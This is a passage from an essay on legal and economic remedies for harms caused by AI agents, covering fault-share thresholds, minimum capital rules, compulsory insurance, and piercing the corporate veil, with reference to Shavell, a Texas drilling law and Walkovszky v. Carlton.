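Under some such rules, a small difference in blame can greatly change how much a victim collects. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, describes one under which a defendant pays all the damages if it bears at least 51 per cent of the fault. Suppose the victim has lost $100,000, the deployer has money and the user has none. The victim can collect all $100,000 from the deployer if it is 51 per cent at fault, but only $50,000 if it is 50 per cent at fault. The same could happen with a rich developer and a deployer whose fund is empty. The developer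 might then spend its money on persuading the jury to lower its share of the fault by one percentage point. A rule that let victims collect everything from either party would avoid this, although a developer might end up paying for a deployer's carelessness.

Zucca would also require developers to hold enough capital to pay for defects. Liability alone would not be enough, because a small laboratory whose model thousands of companies use could be as unable to pay damages as any of those companies.

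### Requiring capital or insurance

A legislature could require every agent's fund to hold a minimum amount, although American states have moved away from such rules for companies in general. By 1986, for example, Kentucky had dropped its requirement that a new company start with $1,000, which would have covered only a minor accident.

A high minimum asset requirement can keep out worthwhile businesses. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm but causes only $100,000 on average, because accidents are rare. If its owner would willingly pay that $100,000, the plant may well be worth running, but a rule requiring $2 million of assets would shut him out. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell shows that, for this reason, the best minimum is lower than the full harm. He also finds that such requirements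 tend to be a bad idea when only a firm's own customers are at risk, since they can consider the danger before they buy, an opportunity the guest in Sacramento never had.

Compulsory insurance lets someone with a good plan and little money take part, as long as they can afford the premium. Few such people would buy enough insurance voluntarily, because much of the premium would cover losses they could never have paid themselves. For someone with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover, that share would be 70%.

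Suppose the law makes the Sacramento company buy $10 million of insurance. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, the premium is $200,000 a year without the engineer and $100,000 with her. Hiring her saves the company $100,000 a year in premiums, however many funds it has, and any victims are paid in full.

This works only if the insurer can find out whether the company has hired her. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the company has no financial reason to hire her. A company with a single $6 million fund would have hired her if it had been uninsured, so the insurance would have made it less careful. Soviet law banned liability insurance, apparently because officials feared that insured people would become careless.

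Insurers of AI agents could easily check some precautions. For example, records would show whether an engineer had approved each cancellation. Insurers would find it much harder to judge how carefully a developer had trained its model. Shavell similarly expects an insurer to have more trouble assessing a nuclear plant's staff training than its safety equipment.

A 2001 Texas law tested compulsory insurance by requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage that they could not pay for themselves. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* describes how the economist Judson Boomhower compared large and small drillers' responses. He found that some small drillers with poor environmental records left the business and that the industry's environmental record improved. This is encouraging, but one oil spill does not cause another, and AI agents might fail together. If a thousand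 insured agents did so on the same day, an insurer that had set its reserves by the 99.5 per cent standard might run out of money too.

### Reaching the owner

A court can also disregard an underfunded company and make its owners pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. New York's highest court decided that underfunding alone was not enough reason to do this to Carlton. It said that thousands of drivers who each owned a cab through a company with the minimum insurance would also lose their protection. If the $10,000 minimum was too low, it said, the legislature should raise it.

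Judge Kenneth Keating dissented. He argued that the organisers had deliberately given the companies too little money and continually drained out the income, although a fleet on the road 24 hours a day was bound to injure people. In his view, the legislature had set the minimum insurance for owners who could not afford more, and had not meant to shelter owners whose profits could have paid for better coverage. He cited a California case about a girl who drowned in a public swimming pool. The company that ran the pool had never had substantial assets, and the court held one of its organisers personally liable.

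Walkovszky then amended his complaint to allege that Carlton and the others were running the fleet as their personal business. In 1968, almost six years after the accident, the New York Appellate Division let that claim go ahead, with one judge dissenting.

Even an uncertain threat of this kind can make an owner more careful. Suppose the Sacramento company believes there is a 50 per cent chance that a court would ignore its ten funds and make it pay the full $10 million. The engineer then saves it $53,000 a year on average, which is just enough to justify hiring her. At 25 per cent, she saves it only $29,500, so it doesn't hire her. The Bestfoods research suggests that companies respond to such odds, since pollution rose after the Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies liable.

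A judge deciding whether a taxi company had enough money can look at what taxi accidents usually cost. Nobody has comparable records for a new kind of AI agent, so an owner could plausibly say that $600,000 had seemed ample. A statute that set a minimum for each type of work would give the judge a standard for the fund, but Carlton avoided liability because his companies had met their statutory minimum. The statute would need to say that meeting the minimum does not protect an owner who could have afforded more.

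For a known danger such as a cancelled gas inspection, a regulator could order the company to have an engineer check, however much money its funds held. Shavell points out that the regulator's knowledge of what to require limits how well such rules work. Under these rules, the company also doesn't pay for the explosions that happen anyway, so it may still use more agents than it should.
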